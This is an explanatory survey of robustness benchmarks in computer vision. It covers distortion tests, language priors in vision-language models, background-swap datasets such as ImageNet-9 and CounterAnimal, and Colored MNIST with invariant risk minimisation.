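Li and colleagues tested human performance in a laboratory study with 19 participants. Each participant sat in a dark cabin, saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Everyone judged 600 images, making 11,400 trials in total, and high accuracy earned a bonus. The practice rounds used different distortions so that participants could not learn the test distortions in advance.

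The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best models were far ahead on the other three distortions. This is a large change from earlier studies, which found people well ahead of models on distorted images.

However, comparing the best model with the best person favours the models. Li and colleagues could pick the best of 58 models, but only about six people saw each kind of distortion, because each participant saw two kinds. The average person scored 47.0% overall, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading chatbots in 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

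Equal accuracy does not mean that people and models see images the same way. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which records whether two observers get the same images right and wrong:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies. Suppose a person and a model are each right 60% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of images. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images.

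Li and colleagues report that consistency between models and people ranges from 0 to 0.4 in one place and from 0.15 to 0.45 in another. Both ranges are far below 1, but no two participants judged the same image, so the study cannot show how consistent people are with each other.

Individual mistakes also suggest that models and people use different strategies. GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies. Some vision transformers were more accurate than people on images covered with stickers, probably because they used the bits of background still visible between the stickers.

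### Do such artificial distortions matter?

Li and colleagues use LAION-C's artificial distortions, such as 1,000 coloured stars placed over an image, as a proxy for unforeseen inputs. They argue that a test of unfamiliar conditions has to be artificial because any realistic corruption is probably already on the web. Few users will ever encounter these distortions, so LAION-C is a poor guide to how a model will handle the problems it usually faces.

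This reply assumes that a model that handles one unfamiliar distortion well will handle others well, which LAION-C's results support only in part. Stickers and geometric shapes both hide most of the object. BEiT-v2, which was trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images, scored 43.8% on stickers, the second-best result in the main table, but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, not far above chance. If a model's scores can differ this much on two similar distortions, its average over six may not reliably predict its score on a seventh.

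*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, a tool that uses realistic corruptions, unlike LAION-C. A language model picks the corruptions from a list based on a description of the field of use, such as clouds for satellite images. CLIP was the most robust of the three models tested overall, but SigLIP did better in some fields. Such a test is more useful for choosing a model for a known job, though the model may have seen similar corruptions in training.

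Familiar corruptions can also help find real failures. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked images by classifiers' confidence in the correct label under digital corruption. Re-photographing the 20% with the lowest confidence from a screen exposed 67% of the failures that occurred under mild conditions, compared with 58% when they ranked by confidence on the clean images.

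### Language priors in vision-language models

Chatbots that accept pictures add another difficulty, because the question often reveals part of the answer. A model that expects stop signs to be red can answer "red" when asked the colour of one, without using the picture. Researchers call such expectations language priors. If a tester blurs the picture until nothing is visible, the model will still answer "red", and the tester may wrongly conclude that it is robust to blur.

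The remedy is to ask the same questions with no image at all. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, call the difference the visual gain:

visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy without images

Nine open models were tested on samples from two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, which mostly tests perception, average accuracy was about 88% with images and 41% without, a visual gain of 46.7 points. On MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level knowledge and reasoning, it was about 36% with images and 24% without, a gain of 11.9 points, so the models kept about two-thirds of their score without the images.

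In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.3, a large language model with no vision of its own. The combined model answered 62.89% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images and 41.85% without. On most of the same questions, extreme noise lowered accuracy by 21.42 points, about as much as the images had added. The model's remaining accuracy of about 40% therefore did not show any ability to see through noise.

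Models can also use the rest of a picture to infer details they cannot see. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests this with selectively blurred scientific figures. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 on clear figures, 88.9 when the blur hid details it could infer from the rest of the figure, and 81.7 when it hid details it could not. This kind of inference is often useful, but it makes it hard to tell whether a model with a small drop in accuracy saw the degraded details or inferred them.

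### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues built their benchmark from 49 kinds of image alteration. They applied 42 at three strengths each and the other seven, such as mirror flips and colour inversion, as on-off changes, for a total of 133 settings. They ran these on 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions, leaving the text unchanged. The full study covers 11 models from four families, including two reasoning variants reported separately.

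How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Strong dimming lowered MMBench accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. A resampling operation called "upsample" was the most harmful, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models are vulnerable to changes in spatial structure because they cut each image into small square patches. Frosted-glass blur moves fine detail within and between patches, whereas dimming leaves it in place. They did not test this explanation directly.

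Some of the losses may come from flaws in the benchmark rather than errors by the model. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. These changes can alter the correct answer to a question about which object is on top or what colour a car is, but the benchmark keeps the old answer. Frosted-glass blur also lowered scores more at its mildest setting than at its strongest, so its severity levels may be badly ordered.

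To account for language priors, Saxena and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the visual gain. They call this ratio the relative corruption error, although it differs from the ImageNet-C measure of the same name. A ratio of 100% means the corruption has removed the whole benefit of the image. A drop of 6 points is about 13% of the average visual gain on MMBench but about 50% on MMMU-Pro.

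The correction is important, but it becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. The small model Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, gained only 7.1 points from images on MMMU-Pro. Its average relative error was −6.8%, meaning it did slightly better on altered images than on clean ones. With 532 questions, sampling error alone is about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that corruption helped.

### BENCH-C and unstable answers

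In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) address language priors through their choice of questions. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and ran three small models on corrupted versions of the images. They kept the questions on which all three models changed their answers as the corruption became more severe, then selected a varied subset. The resulting benchmark, BENCH-C, has 849 questions, each tested with 19 corruption types at five severities, for a total of 80,655 corrupted image-question pairs.

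This selection removes many questions that a model can answer from the text alone. It also makes failure rates higher than they would be on ordinary questions, so BENCH-C is better for studying how answers change than for estimating how often they do.

Sui and colleagues tested 13 models, and every model lost accuracy on average across all corruptions and severities, from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. They also report that mild corruption can sometimes raise accuracy. Corruption changed 12.04% of answers from right to wrong and 4.82% from wrong to right.

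Such a correction doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the image better. If corruption makes a model guess among four options, it will be right a quarter of the time, including on questions it used to get wrong. Sui and colleagues found that stronger corruption brought larger apparent improvements on those questions and larger losses on the ones the model used to get right, as we would expect if its answers were unstable.

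They also look for changes that accuracy misses. Let C be the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and 1 if that answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Let S measure how evenly the model spreads its confidence over the options. Their robustness alignment score (RAS) uses the changes in both:

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

The brackets [x]₊ keep positive values and replace negative values with zero. Suppose a model's confidence in the right answer falls from 90% to 40%, but that answer remains its first choice. Accuracy is unchanged, while C rises from 0.1 to 0.6. If the remaining confidence is now spread across the other options, S also rises, the two penalty terms are zero, and the RAS is −0.5. If the model instead becomes more confident in a wrong answer, the first penalty makes the score even worse.

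The choice of measure affects which model looks best. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, but the largest drop and the worst RAS. A model with more right answers can also lose more of them, so the RAS can't replace accuracy when choosing a model.

### Results for newer models

Tests published in the second half of 2026 suggest that noise still harms some leading models, by amounts that depend heavily on the task. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 273 questions that combine text, pictures or video, and sound. Heavy visual noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.15% to 73.57% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 15.64 points. Low resolution and defocus blur had little effect on either model, and some scores rose slightly. Those small gains are unreliable because human checkers had removed about a fifth of the altered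 pictures and sound clips as too hard to interpret. The sound and text may also have made up for what the models could not see.

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses on computer-drawn scenes that test geometry and physical reasoning. The paper added Gaussian noise at three strengths. At the strongest, Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1 points, the largest drop among ten models, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1. If the paper's pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual, its strongest noise falls between the second and third of ImageNet-C's five severities.

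Some of this stability may come from guessing, since noise can't do much harm to answers that don't depend on the image. Jawaid and colleagues calculated the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. On clean images, four of the ten models scored less than 13 points above that level.

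## ImageNet-9: swapping the background behind an object

ImageNet-9 keeps the object in an image and changes the background, whereas blur and noise degrade both. This lets testers measure how much a classifier depends on the background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark and a public competition called the Backgrounds Challenge.

### How the test images are made

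The nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each merges related ImageNet classes, from 16 kinds of fish to 116 kinds of dog. Xiao and colleagues merged them because they needed photos with a bounding box (a rectangle an annotator has drawn around the object), and the original narrow classes had too few. The final set has 5,045 training photos and 450 test photos per class.

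A box is enough to remove an object but not to cut it out, because the corners of the box contain background. To cut objects out, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a box and uses colour and edges to separate the object from the background. They then checked the test images by hand and dropped those where the cut-out missed the object or included a lot of background.

| Variant | Object | Background |
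|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with copied scenery | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another photo of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a photo of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a photo of the next class in the list |

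Only-BG-T images cover the object with repeated copies of the largest strip of scenery outside its box. The paper avoids neural networks that fill in missing parts of a picture, because such a network might have learned that flowers often have insects on them and add one. The tiled images also supply the backgrounds for the three mixed sets.

### The background gap

The main score compares two of the mixed sets:

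background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

In Mixed-Same, a dog appears in front of scenery from another dog photo, which may help a model recognise the dog. In Mixed-Rand, the scenery gives no information about the label. The table compares two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on ImageNet photos from the nine classes. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

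| Training set | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

The baseline is Mixed-Same because cutting and pasting can cause errors of its own. Cut-outs have rough edges and sometimes a thin rim of the old background. Both mixed sets have these flaws and the original photos don't, so subtracting one mixed score from the other should remove most of their effect. With the original photos as the baseline, the two copies of ResNet-50 would lose 19.9 and 20.7 points and seem about equally dependent on backgrounds. But the ImageNet-trained copy loses 13.9 of its 19.9 points even when the new background comes from the object's own class.

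A small gap doesn't mean high accuracy on unhelpful backgrounds. Both copies classify about 76% of Mixed-Rand images correctly, and the nine-class copy has the larger gap because it does better when the background matches the object. The gap is therefore most useful alongside the Mixed-Rand score.

In the 2020 tests, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on more photos of the same classes hardly changed the gap, and training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced it by only 2.3 points.

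Researchers still use the benchmark, and newer models do much better on it. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 87.1% on Mixed-Rand for a mid-sized version of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. That is 10.8 points higher than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but both models have a gap of 6.0 points. Rubinstein and colleagues measured 91.9% on Mixed-Rand for a large CLIP model, which leaves little room for improvement.

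The scoring rule can also affect results for models with 1,000 classes, because 630 of those classes lie outside the nine. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies the test to 24 such models and adds up the probabilities of the narrow classes within each broad one, so an answer such as "seashore" doesn't compete with "fish".

### How much models get from backgrounds

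Models can beat chance by learning from backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues trained models on pictures with the object removed and tested them on the original photos. The models scored between 40% and 50%, while random guessing would give 11%.

Some of this signal comes from the removed object rather than the scenery. The black rectangle in Only-BG-B shows roughly how big the object was, and size is a clue to class. A model trained only on cut-out objects against black still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures. The silhouettes in No-FG also show the object's shape, and the nine-class ResNet-50 scored 56% on them, compared with 34% on black rectangles.

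Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many photos a model could classify only with the help of the background by counting those it got right in the original version but wrong in the Mixed-Rand version. These made up about 35% of the photos. The background misled the model into a wrong answer on only about 3%.

The 35% figure probably overstates the need for scenery. Moving an object to a random background removes helpful scenery, but it also adds paste marks and possibly scenery that points to the wrong class. The model in this experiment, trained on the smaller set of photos with boxes, lost 12 points just from moving to Mixed-Same.

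### Adversarial backgrounds

Testing with random backgrounds measures their average effect. To find the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would cause the model to predict the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. The most effective insect background caused a ResNet-50 to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

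The 87.5% figure shows that a search usually finds a harmful background, but it is weak evidence of how often one would occur by chance. The search also chooses backgrounds for a specific model, so another model would be tested on different images and the two scores would not be comparable.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, addresses this by fixing the hard backgrounds in advance. The experiment has eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, and a pairing assigns each kind of object its own background, such as the sea for all trucks. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested it on 20 other classifiers with new photos.

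Li also measured the effect of pasting itself by pasting each object back onto its own background. Six of the 20 test classifiers failed this check because their number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The other 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, so some backgrounds are hard for models in general. However, most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the drop was too uncertain to meet Li's standard for a transferable effect.

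### Training on random backgrounds

An obvious remedy is to train on pictures whose backgrounds give no information about the label. Xiao and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50 on the smaller training set (accuracy in percent):

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
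| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 |

Training on Mixed-Rand almost eliminates the background gap. It raises accuracy by 18 points on random backgrounds and by 22 on Mixed-Next, where every background comes from an image of a different class. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary photos by nearly 13 points.

Most of that drop in accuracy may come from training on pasted pictures rather than from losing background information. Models trained on Mixed-Same (middle row) also lost 11 points on ordinary photos, even though they could still use scenery to predict the class.

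A model can also ignore backgrounds without training on pasted pictures. Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model. The first stage processes the whole picture and selects the regions that seem to belong to the object, and the second classifies the object from those regions alone. The model's background gap was 2.4 points, and it scored 97.5% on the original photos, only 0.6 points below the mid-sized DINOv2.

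Removing the background depends on finding the object. Rubinstein and colleagues cut each Mixed-Rand picture into candidate objects and gave CLIP one of them on a grey background. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.2% when they used the correct label to help choose the candidate, but fell to 88.6% when they chose without it.

### What the pasted pictures mix together

Subtracting accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same removes the effect of pasting only if pasting lowers accuracy equally on both sets, which it may not. Suppose GrabCut leaves a rim of water around a fish. The rim blends in when the new background is also water, but it forms a visible outline on a road. That outline could make the fish harder to recognize and widen the gap. The rim could also narrow the gap, because it still shows some of the fish's original background.

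Random backgrounds also produce scenes that almost never occur, such as a fish on a road. A model's errors on these images show that the background influences its answers, but not how often it will fail on real photos, where unusual backgrounds are rarer and usually less strange. Mismatches in lighting, scale and perspective add to the difficulty, and the accuracy gap doesn't distinguish their effect from that of an unlikely pairing of object and background.

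### Is using the background a mistake?

People use backgrounds too, although calling the background a shortcut suggests that a good model would ignore it. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) cites experiments in which people detected objects faster and more accurately in familiar settings than in unusual ones.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, give examples of context helping and misleading recognition. Recognising a particular dog may be nearly impossible without seeing its owners beside it, but a cheetah photographed after a rare snowfall in South Africa could be mistaken for a snow leopard. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025), they object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as a "spurious correlation". They propose combining a prediction from the object with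 one from the full picture.

Context can help or hurt, depending on whether it still predicts the object. In the earlier example, 95% of cows and 5% of camels stand on grass, so seeing grass makes "cow" 19 times more likely relative to "camel". If the animal's blurred outline favours "camel" by 4 to 1, and the two animals are equally common, the combined odds are 19 to 4, or almost 5 to 1, in favour of "cow". "Cow" is therefore the best answer as long as those percentages hold. If animals stand on grass or sand at random, as in Mixed-Rand, the best answer is "camel".

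The background gap therefore measures how much a model relies on the background. Whether that reliance is a fault depends on where the model will be used. It may be reasonable in a wildlife app, where most cows will be in fields, but a model in a car also has to recognise a cow on a motorway.

Models seem to be better than people at classifying images from the background alone. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) compared volunteers with AlexNet on 127 merged ImageNet classes. The volunteers were about 6 points more accurate when only the object was visible, but AlexNet was far more accurate when only the background was visible. This shows that AlexNet had learned more of the links between backgrounds and labels in ImageNet than the volunteers had, but not that it relied on them too much when the object was visible.

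### Accuracy and semantic distance

ImageNet-9 has matching and non-matching backgrounds but no scale for how well a background matches the object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) introduced one in *How Far Is Too Far?*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, combines objects from 918 ImageNet classes with scenes whose original object they had removed. They filled the holes with a neural network, inspected every result, and repeated the process where traces of the object remained.

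They define the distance between two classes by how a trained classifier separates them. For every class i, a classifier has a list of weights, uᵢ, that it uses to score that class. The distance between classes i and j is

D(i,j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

which is small when the two lists point in similar directions. They rescale these distances and average them over ten classifiers. For each scene, they then rank the ImageNet classes by their distance from the class of the object that was there before. If a scene used to contain a hen, other birds rank near the top.

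Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models on 953,862 pasted pictures. Every model became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the nearest 25 ranks and the farthest 25, with an average drop of 14.5. CLIP followed the same trend. This comparison uses pasted pictures at both ends, so it has the same advantage as the Mixed-Same baseline.

Results on the background-only scenes suggest a reason for the decline. When models named the wrong class for an empty scene, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object, almost nine times as many as expected by chance. The background seems to push a model towards a family of related classes, which helps if the new object belongs to that family and hurts otherwise.

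Their checks for paste marks go further than those for ImageNet-9. They chose each object's size and position without regard to distance. After they adjusted for size, position and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out, a decline of 9.9 points remained. On a separate sample, adjusting for jumps in colour and brightness along the outline made almost no further difference. They could not rule out that distant pairs also match less well in other visual ways, such as lighting or viewpoint.

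Accuracy fell with distance on average, but it tended to rise for 76 of the 260 backgrounds. Most of the strong declines were in natural scenes, while rises were more common in scenes with people or buildings. Bersch and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that people expect a narrower range of objects in a forest than in a house, and that models may have learned similar associations.

The steady decline in accuracy also depends on how distance is measured. When distance was the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, accuracy fell and then rose as distance increased. Distances based on how similar the classes' photos look gave a similar U shape. The steady decline therefore applies to distance as classifiers learn it, which may not match human ideas of what belongs together.

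Eight of the ten classifiers that defined the distances were also among the 35 tested, so the result could be circular. However, models from unrelated families declined by 13.3 points on average, only slightly less than the 15.4 points for those eight. The decline also appeared when the distances came from three networks that had learned their features without labels, though the researchers still used ImageNet labels to fit the final layer.

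One widely used vision transformer misclassified some pictures even though many parts of its internal image grid contained evidence for the right object. Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that sometimes switches to the model's second choice, based on how the evidence is spread over the grid. The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they chose its settings on the same pictures they used to measure the gain. Most of the decline in accuracy came from pictures where the network showed little sign of detecting the object.

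### CounterAnimal: backgrounds in natural photos

Natural photos avoid paste marks and impossible scenes but offer less control over the object. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photos. The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 photos per animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photos and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photos with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group.

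The final set has 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The selecting model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Here are some of the overall results, in percent, with drops in percentage points:

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
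| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, and so did those trained on more strictly filtered data such as DataComp. Training on more data alone did not reliably reduce the drop.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the correlations in this set. That conclusion is limited because they chose the photos using a CLIP model's errors, so the set over-represents CLIP models' weaknesses. Photos chosen using an ImageNet model's errors might favour CLIP. The 30-point drop for the CLIP model used for selection probably also includes some chance errors that the selection picked up.

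As described earlier, replacing the backgrounds with grey removed only part of one CLIP model's drop. Rubinstein and colleagues found that grey backgrounds made almost no difference for two other strong CLIP models, including the one trained on DataComp, leaving gaps of about 10 and 6 points. Pose may explain some of the remaining drop. One of the largest drops in CounterAnimal is for vultures, which the selecting model recognised 87.8% of the time against the sky and 41.8% of the time in trees. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded and may be partly hidden by branches.

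## Colored MNIST: a colour that predicts the label in training and misleads at test

ImageNet-9 tests for correlations already present in ImageNet. In Colored MNIST, researchers add the correlation themselves, so they know exactly how strong it is. Arjovsky and colleagues made the dataset to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method they introduced in the same paper. They took MNIST, which contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and coloured each digit red or green. The colour predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but it is wrong for 90% of the test images.

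### How the images get their labels and colours

The construction has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Colour the digit to match the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but switch the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

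An environment is a set of images made under the same conditions. The environments differ only in the probability of switching the colour, which is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

A rule that uses only the colour is right whenever step 3 left the colour alone, and a rule that uses only the digit is right whenever step 2 left the label alone. This gives the following accuracies, in percent:

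| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Digit only | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Both colours appear in training and testing, so this is purely a correlation shift. With the two training environments pooled, the OoD-Bench measures described earlier give a D_cor of 0.75 and a D_div of 0.

### Why ERM prefers colour

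ERM pools the two training environments, where the colour is right 85% of the time on average. When the digit and the colour point to different labels, the colour is right about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule for the training data therefore follows the colour whenever the two disagree.

The digit still affects how confident a model should be, because the label is about 94% certain when digit and colour agree. Training with ERM therefore encourages a network to learn both. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) found that such a network scored 14.0% on test digits with reversed colours but 71.0% on grey ones. It had learned the shapes but mostly relied on colour when it was present, much as Bissoto and colleagues found with their coloured squares.

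The test depends on the flipped labels. If every label matched its digit, a rule based on the digit would make no training errors, and ERM would tend to learn it. Colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does only if the label noise exceeds the colour's average error of 15%. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a similar reason for keeping the noise: the task should not be perfectly deterministic.

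The order of the steps also matters, because a colour based on the final label carries information about the label flips that the digit does not contain. If the colour were based on the preliminary label with the same 15% error, it would match the final label only 67.5% of the time and would add nothing to what the digit already shows.

### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM makes use of the difference between the two training environments. It needs to know which environment each image came from, but not which feature is misleading. It looks for features Φ for which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every training environment:

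minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment e separately

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. A red image has the label 1 about 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, so the best classifier based on colour differs between them. An image of a digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1 about 75% of the time in both, so the digit meets the condition.

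This problem is hard to solve exactly because each condition is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the conditions with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the whole network, which gives each image a score, and w is a number that multiplies every score. The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

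For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error. Using only colour, the best score for a red image is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. A score of 0.7, halfway between them, gives derivatives of 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is positive. Using only shape, the best score for a digit from 5 to 9 is 0.5 in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

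Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over ten runs where they trained a network:

| Method | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal digit-only rule | 75 | 75 |

Compared with ERM, IRM is about 17 percentage points less accurate in training and about 50 points more accurate at test. The greyscale baseline does better still at test, but building it requires already knowing that colour is misleading. IRM is not fully invariant. Among images with the same score, the share with label 1 still differs between environments, especially at very high and very low scores.

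Giving more weight to the harder training environment would not stop a model from favouring colour over the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the error in the worst environment amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors across environments. Here, predicting from colour gives an average error between 10% and 20% whatever the weights, which is lower than the 25% error from predicting with the digit. Minimising the error on the worst group could help if the groups were combinations of label and colour, but this requires knowing the misleading feature in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends this worst-group method.

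### When the practical penalty misses the stable cue

The penalty tests only whether rescaling all the scores would lower the loss, a weaker condition than the one it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) studied the difference in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using a simplified Colored MNIST whose input is two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. With the original error rates, the exact and practical versions of IRM both rely on the digit.

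They then set the digit's error to 10% and the colour's errors to 20% and 25%. The digit is now the stronger cue as well as the stable one, so the problem should be easier. With a very large λ, however, the method learns a certain mixture of the two cues, because that mixture also satisfies the practical condition and has a lower training loss than the digit alone. When the colour's error rises to 90%, the mixture's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for exact IRM.

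More training environments do not help if the colour's error stays below 28% in all of them. In this family of environments, any predictor that satisfies the practical condition in two environments satisfies it in all the others.

The failure in this example concerns confidence rather than accuracy, since all three predictors choose the label that the digit indicates and are right 90% of the time. It occurs only when the digit's error is below about 14.6% (or above 85.4%), so it could not have appeared in the original dataset, which has 25% noise. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks on coloured digits, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. Its disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately.

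IRM selects whatever is stable across the training environments, whether or not a person would regard it as the core feature. The digit and the colour are interchangeable in the two-bit version, so if the colour's error stayed fixed while the digit's varied, exact IRM would keep the colour and discard the digit. The practical penalty would fail in the same cases as before, with the roles of the digit and the colour swapped.

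Chance variation causes a further difficulty. Even if the digit's true error is 25% everywhere, it might be 24.5% in one sample and 25.5% in another. In an example with three such environments, strictly enforcing the practical condition ruled out every predictor except one that gives every image a score of zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

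### Environments that do not reveal the problem

IRM can reject a misleading cue only if the cue's link with the label changes between training environments. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) made a different set of coloured digits, with two colours unique to each digit. They tried two ways of dividing the training data for IRM. One used four environments, each with a single colour per digit. The other used two environments that contained all the colours, in proportions of 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other.

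IRM did no better than ERM in either case, although a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. This is probably because each colour belonged to only one digit, so colour predicted the label perfectly in every training environment. The environments differed in how common each colour was but not in which digit it indicated, so colour met IRM's condition.

### Choosing settings with the test data

Researchers usually choose a training method's settings, such as λ and the learning rate, by trying several combinations and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out training data. On Colored MNIST, this favours the wrong model, because following the colour gives 85% accuracy on that data and following the digit gives only 75%.

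According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. This gave IRM an advantage in the published comparison. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods over 100 random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss on the original dataset. But choosing the network with the best training objective would have given a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

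Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this choice matters. Both had also worked on the IRM paper. They built DomainBed, a testbed that gives every method the same 20 tries at finding good settings, and compared three ways of choosing among them. The table shows accuracy in the environment with reversed colours, in percent:

| How they chose the settings | ERM | IRM |
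|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy on a training environment left out of training | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Held-out images from the test environment | 30.0 | 65.2 |

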